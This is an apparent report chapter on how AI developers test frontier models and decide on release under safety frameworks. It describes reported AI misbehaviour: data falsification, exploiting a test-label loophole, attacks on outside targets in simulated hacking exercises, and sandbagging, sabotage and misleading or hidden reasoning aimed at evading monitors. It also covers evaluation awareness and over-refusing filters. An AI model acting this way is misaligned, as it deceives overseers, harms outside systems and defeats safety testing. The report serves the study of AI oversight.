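Test conclusions are especially uncertain near a threshold, and safeguards take time to build. Developers can therefore set an early-warning level, a score below the threshold that triggers closer testing and preparation before the model becomes dangerous.

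Suppose a company believes a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test. Scores have been rising by up to 8 points between rounds of testing, and better elicitation has typically added another 10 points after the first attempt. To allow for both, the company should set its alarm at about 42%. A model that scores 45% isn't dangerous by the company's own standard, but it could be by the next round, or could already be if the testers missed something.

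A wide safety margin causes false alarms, which delay harmless models and may lead staff to ignore the warning, while a narrow one leaves no time to prepare. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to add safety margins to their risk thresholds to allow for uncertainty and safeguard failures, but the passage the Future of Life Institute quotes does not specify how large the margins should be.

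### How much a clean result proves

Developers also test how often a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users. It is easy to read too much into a test that finds no failures. If a model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%.

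But a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million runs, and a popular model may handle a million requests in well under a day. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of runs. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

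A test needs many runs to reliably detect rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that in a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to detect the behaviour in that model.

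This arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand repetitions of one scenario provide little evidence about a different scenario. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. The result doesn't show the upper limit of Astra's ability, because a far more capable model would also have scored 100%. OpenAI has for this reason retired the tests it used to assess High cyber capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biological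 tests in the table.

High scores can also reflect memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly documented flaw and used that instead. Its training data probably included material about the second flaw, so the success is weaker evidence that it can attack unfamiliar software.

Developers respond by writing tests from material that no model could have seen. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6.2 Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so memory probably doesn't explain most of its lead. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI also collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had Astra predict which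 hypotheses they would support. Each result is worth almost five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

New tests can also have faults. In one of OpenAI's biological tests, models had to identify which proteins in a group of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that only one protein in each group would bind, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and has retired the test. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were exploiting loopholes in tests more often.

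Replacing tests this often makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the questions, because a new test has no earlier results to compare with.

### Models that show signs of recognising a test

All these methods assume that a model performs the same way in a test as in ordinary use, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour or written reasoning suggests it has recognised a test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, unless OpenAI changes course, future models in the series should be assumed to be evaluation-aware at all times. He is extrapolating from a few models, but the assumption is sensible for anyone designing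 a test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it thinks the setting isn't real. On tests of ability, it might hold back. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledged that those capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believed.

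Apollo found expressions of awareness in 41% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Given so much awareness and only three days for testing, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. This weakens the 0.17% figure for falsified data more than any question about the number of runs does.

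The main response has been to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, replayed them up to the last step, and had Astra continue in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, far below the rate in Apollo's scenarios but well above the 0.76% in the original work. Serious misbehaviour was 53% less common than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Expressed awareness therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, though this check cannot detect awareness that a model never puts into words.

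Bad behaviour by a model that has recognised a test is also hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited its use more explicitly. Astra often reasoned, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked outside targets. The institute was running further experiments to measure how much this reasoning affects Astra's behaviour.

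## How test results decide what is released

When tests show that a model exceeds a threshold, or cannot rule that out, the developer usually adds safeguards, tests them, and estimates the remaining risk rather than abandoning the model. Someone with authority then accepts or rejects that risk, and the developer publishes part of the reasoning.

### The first precautionary releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In a trial before the release, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its weapons threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it applied the protections that its policy at the time tied to the threshold,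 called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic had already described four planned layers of protection against misuse in October 2024. Access controls would determine who could use a model with fewer restrictions. Classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers, would block dangerous exchanges as they happened. Slower monitoring would examine conversations afterwards, and a rapid-response process would deal with new jailbreaks. Anthropic also planned to protect the model's weights by requiring more than one person to authorise access to them. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but without ASL-3 protections, because it judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

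OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The company therefore added a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a second model that judged whether the answers in them were dangerous.

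The precautions hindered ordinary users fairly little in both cases, because few of them ask for the kind of biological help that the filters block. Precaution is harder in cybersecurity because someone repairing a program often needs to find the same flaw as someone attacking it. A filter that stops attackers therefore also gets in the way of defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including operating systems and web browsers. A general release would have given attackers the same ability before the software's makers could repair the flaws, so Anthropic let these organisations start on the repairs first.

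No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the company to restrict Mythos Preview, because none covers cyberattacks. A revision that took effect on 2 April had clarified that Anthropic could still take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, and the company used similar discretion with Mythos Preview. A developer can evidently be more cautious than its framework requires, but nobody could have predicted the restriction by reading the policy, which contained no standard for deciding when to lift it.

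### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra went from first warning to release in four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

That uncertainty was enough to trigger stricter rules inside the company. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools and required its strictest security for any computing work involving the model. Much of the work on Astra stopped until staff had moved it to better protected systems. Safety research had priority in the move.

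After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

The Critical finding required safeguards against two dangers: people might use Astra to attack others, or Astra might attack someone without being told to. To assess the first danger, OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks, and it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 60% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check conversations, and it has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

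For the second danger, OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident. The company gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

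However, OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. In effect, OpenAI was accepting a model that seemed less inclined to misbehave but whose misbehaviour would be harder to catch. That is reasonable if the tests of inclination are reliable, but evaluation awareness makes them less reliable.

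OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with misuse filters and monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported a similar problem that week at Anthropic, which had updated its Fable and Mythos models partly because critics found that they refused requests too readily.

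### The possible outcomes

A developer has more choices than releasing a model or withholding it:

| Outcome | Examples | Main dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full release with ordinary safeguards | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Abilities that the tests missed |
| Release with extra filters | Claude Opus 4, May 2025; ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | New jailbreaks, theft of the weights |
| Release to selected users | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026; Astra's strongest cyber abilities, September 2026 | Misuse by an approved user or by someone who takes over the account |
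| Internal use only | Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 | Theft, misuse by staff, unauthorised actions by the model |
| No further training for now | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Models that already exist |

The outcomes can overlap. In September the public could use Astra with filters, a few testers could use its full cyber abilities, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

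Most of these decisions are also reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later tighten the filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so it needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

### Residual risk and safety cases

Safeguards that pass their tests still leave some risk, and the developer has to argue that this risk is small enough. A safety case sets out that argument in full, with a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each.

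Anthropic moved towards such arguments as its tests became less informative. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming very difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

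Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks the argument about misaligned AI into eight claims. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm. It considers a model "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Other claims concern how well the company's safeguards would limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong.

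Laying out the argument like this lets readers find its weak points. If a model did have severe, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for that, but says two of them show only that it is "somewhat unlikely". The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which may catch errors of reasoning but does little to show that misalignment is unlikely, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to hide them from readers of the review.

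The layers of a safety case may also fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims and a 10% chance that its safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%. But a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If the safeguards would fail half the time against such a model, the risk is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%, which is five times as high. Astra's ability to evade monitors makes this a practical concern.

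A model can cross a threshold even if its estimated residual risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Who signs off

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Under the current policy, Anthropic normally informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust only after that decision. The trust is a body of outsiders that can choose some of the company's directors.

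The board and the trust must both approve the report if the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. This argument needs extra scrutiny because every company can use it. If five developers each have a dangerous model, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, and all five models stay on the market. When Anthropic relies on this argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

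OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. The board can reverse the decision. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, once a model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body has found its safety case adequate.

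OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat stronger on paper than Anthropic's usual procedure because OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, though this may be hard if the board learns of the decision late. At both companies the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, and delaying a release can be expensive. Across the three frameworks, the only outsiders with a veto are the members of Anthropic's trust, and only when a decision depends heavily on marginal risk. Government bodies test some models before release, but the companies still decide whether to release them.

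Employees can object, though they cannot block a release either. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one possible recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer must be able to reach a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, so many people could recognize and challenge a misleading public version. OpenAI's staff can also report suspected violations of its framework.

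Whoever approves a release depends on the staff who gather the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Developers usually publish their reasoning only after deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published Astra's system card at launch. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months instead of with each model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and disclose where it has removed information from the public version.

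### Models that stay inside the company

A framework that restricts only public release does not cover the period before release, when a model may already be dangerous. During that time, staff use the model, often with fewer filters, and may give it access to the company's code and computers. The model may also be helping to build its successors. A thief could copy the weights, and outsiders might not know that the model existed.

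Anthropic disclosed one such model in a Risk Report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using a model it called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, so rules that took effect only at release would not have applied to it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

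Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. If Anthropic determines that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime. An increase in a model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger this requirement while the model remains internal. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also include any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

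In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for automated AI research. OpenAI's requirements for Critical models apply during development as well as at release. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also required Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at release.

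Even a check before internal use can come too late. The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. By mid-August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

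OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The combined hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first working attack on a browser, but a poorly defended target could be breached much sooner. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

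In September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into effect.

Employees doubt whether such measures will be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted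 the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

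The sources were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how widely their colleagues share these views. But their account of models evading monitors fits what OpenAI had already published about Astra, and neither company disputes the main point in the replies Mills quotes.

Some of the people Mills interviewed favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling outsiders products that draw on them. This would give outside attackers fewer opportunities for misuse, but the models could still act without permission, and far fewer independent researchers could examine them. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models six days after the report. The pause makes Anthropic's rules for internal use more important.

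## How firmly the frameworks bind the companies that write them

Anthropic can change its rules for internal use at any time. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and a list of changes by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice, and the trust cannot veto a change. A company can therefore get out of a promise by changing it first. Much of the criticism of the frameworks concerns changes of this kind.

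### What the wording commits a company to

The current version of Anthropic's policy contains promises of very different strength:

| Anthropic's wording | What it applies to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Public reporting | A definite duty with a deadline |
| "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Help with known weapons | A definite duty, though Anthropic may change the details |
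| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Its own industry standard for known weapons | A forecast, without a guarantee |
| "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work | A target; Anthropic must report failures |
| "we would strongly consider pausing" | Risks that no specific promise covers | A statement of intent |
| "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Recommendations for the whole industry | No duty to comply |

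The firmest promises are about documents and procedures. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but not whether it strongly considered a pause. Even a commitment worded with "will" can allow departures. For example, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow the description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it.

Other companies leave themselves wide discretion too. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. OpenAI did this for its Critical level, so its framework didn't specify what protections Astra would get.

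### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To weaken its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

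The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its filters fall to 60% and still be the more protective of the two. The only remaining constraint would be its own judgement about overall risk, and it could more easily judge weaker filters acceptable once attackers already have access to the rival's model.

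Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If just one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

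These clauses don't cover a very plausible situation in which several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. Anthropic's duty to match the others applies only when all of them have strong safeguards, so a single careless competitor releases it from that duty. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Revisions before 2026

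Some of Anthropic's early revisions fixed rules that had worked badly. The first version of its policy required tests every three months, which led staff to rush them, so in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a numerical safety buffer that its tests could not measure reliably, and added a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic published a list of its lapses under the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

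Two changes in 2025 are harder to defend as lessons from experience. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before its models reached the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Then, on 14 May, it narrowed the security standard for the third level, dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. Anthropic may be right, but it relaxed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

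Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed a model to be released only if its risk score was medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI then replaced that limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement, while Fortune contrasted it with the old limit of "medium risk". The two rules are closer than Fortune's contrast suggests, because the old limit also took safeguards into account, but the new rule no longer sets a fixed score that a model must meet.

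Google DeepMind has widened its framework since 2024 to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that the company reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". According to the index, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger limit, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

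### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, including the promise to pause if the protections were not ready. It also stopped using AI Safety Levels to set requirements for future models, because Anthropic had come to think fixed lists of controls were too rigid.

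In exchange, Anthropic added requirements that it publish Risk Reports, keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review a Risk Report. The new policy also lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, so readers can see the gap between what the company does and what it considers safe.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. The company had hoped that a model crossing one would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, which meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

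The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which said that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

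The RAND example explains why Anthropic could not promise the highest level of security, but not why it dropped its promise to pause, because a company can stop training a model without anyone's help. Anthropic defends that decision by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

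The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction. As of July 2026, the policy still described this situation as one that "has not yet arisen". METR's 2023 proposal dealt with the same problem through an escape clause, but Anthropic gave up the general promise before needing such a clause. The April revision confirmed that the company was free to pause but did not restore a duty to do so.

The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic in July to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". The institute's reviewers described the industry's retreat as a "moving goalpost". The current version of Anthropic's framework, 3.4, does not restore the promise to pause.

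### Reaching a threshold under the new policy

In an amended prospectus dated 10 November 2026, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

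Version 2.2 treated a dramatic acceleration of AI development as a threshold that required safeguards. Version 3.4 instead attaches a list of actions Anthropic plans to take, such as logging all critical development work. The company had already made progress on some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters, ahead of a January 2027 target. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of reaching the threshold.

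It is unclear whether the determination triggers the policy's stricter rules. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic based its determination on expected progress, not on a particular model. The duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead can apply to a model that it "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

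The episode is evidence against the suspicion that a company will always redefine a threshold to avoid reaching it. In July Anthropic had narrowed this threshold, specifying that it would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway, although the case was close. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97 by July, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that point.

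### Two attempts to score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

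Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because these industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination 75%. Companies can adopt audit committees, which banks already use, more easily than they can develop a reliable way to estimate AI risk.

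The most common gaps were basic. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies develop their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

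The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also examines what companies do. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including existing harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. A panel of seven experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
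|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to tie their thresholds to measurable risk. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has numerical thresholds, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release.

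Both assessments put Anthropic first. They are not fully independent, because the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four areas. The institute also bases its framework grades on more than the documents. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each, although neither had published a framework, and it attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation.

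A framework's score mainly shows what outsiders could hold the company to. It can reveal that a promise is vague or that nobody has the authority to enforce it, but not whether staff follow the framework, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their study. A company may also behave better than its framework requires, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A high score does not mean that a promise will last, since Anthropic had the best score in December and withdrew its central commitment in February.

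Checking how a company behaves requires access to the company. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a release without assessing whether the release was safe.

### Do voluntary promises survive competition?

Critics argue that companies keep voluntary promises only while doing so does little harm to their business. The revisions to the frameworks largely support this view. Companies have expanded their promises to publish, test and report, but have weakened their promises to stop or made them more conditional. Stopping harms a company's business far more than publishing, testing or reporting does if rivals continue. Anthropic attributes its change of approach to "a collective action problem", meaning that each company's best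 choice depends on what the others do.

Defenders reply that a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes, and that a company unable to correct them would end up following bad rules or ignoring them. This defence fits the changes to Anthropic's testing schedule well, but it only partly fits version 3 of the company's policy. Anthropic had learned since 2023 that thresholds are ambiguous, but the worry about falling behind careless rivals wasn't new, since METR had discussed it that year. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell learning from retreat unless companies log and justify their changes. Anthropic does both, so its retreat is easier to document than most.

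The defenders also point to what the frameworks have achieved. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic and GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, credit the frameworks with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is a good argument for having written the frameworks but a weaker one for loosening them, because California's law and the European code were already in place when Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks may even give them a reason to promise less.

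In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends voluntary example-setting as a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become much more interested in it. This is believable for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a company that paused could lose its lead and therefore some of the influence that Amodei thinks a leading company has over the others.

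Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

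## Testing and auditing by outsiders

What an outside assessor can learn depends on what the company lets them see. Anyone with an ordinary account can discover that a chatbot answers dangerous questions. But an assessor needs company documents, records or access to staff to learn whether the company knew about the fault, or whether a stronger internal model shares it.

### Degrees of access

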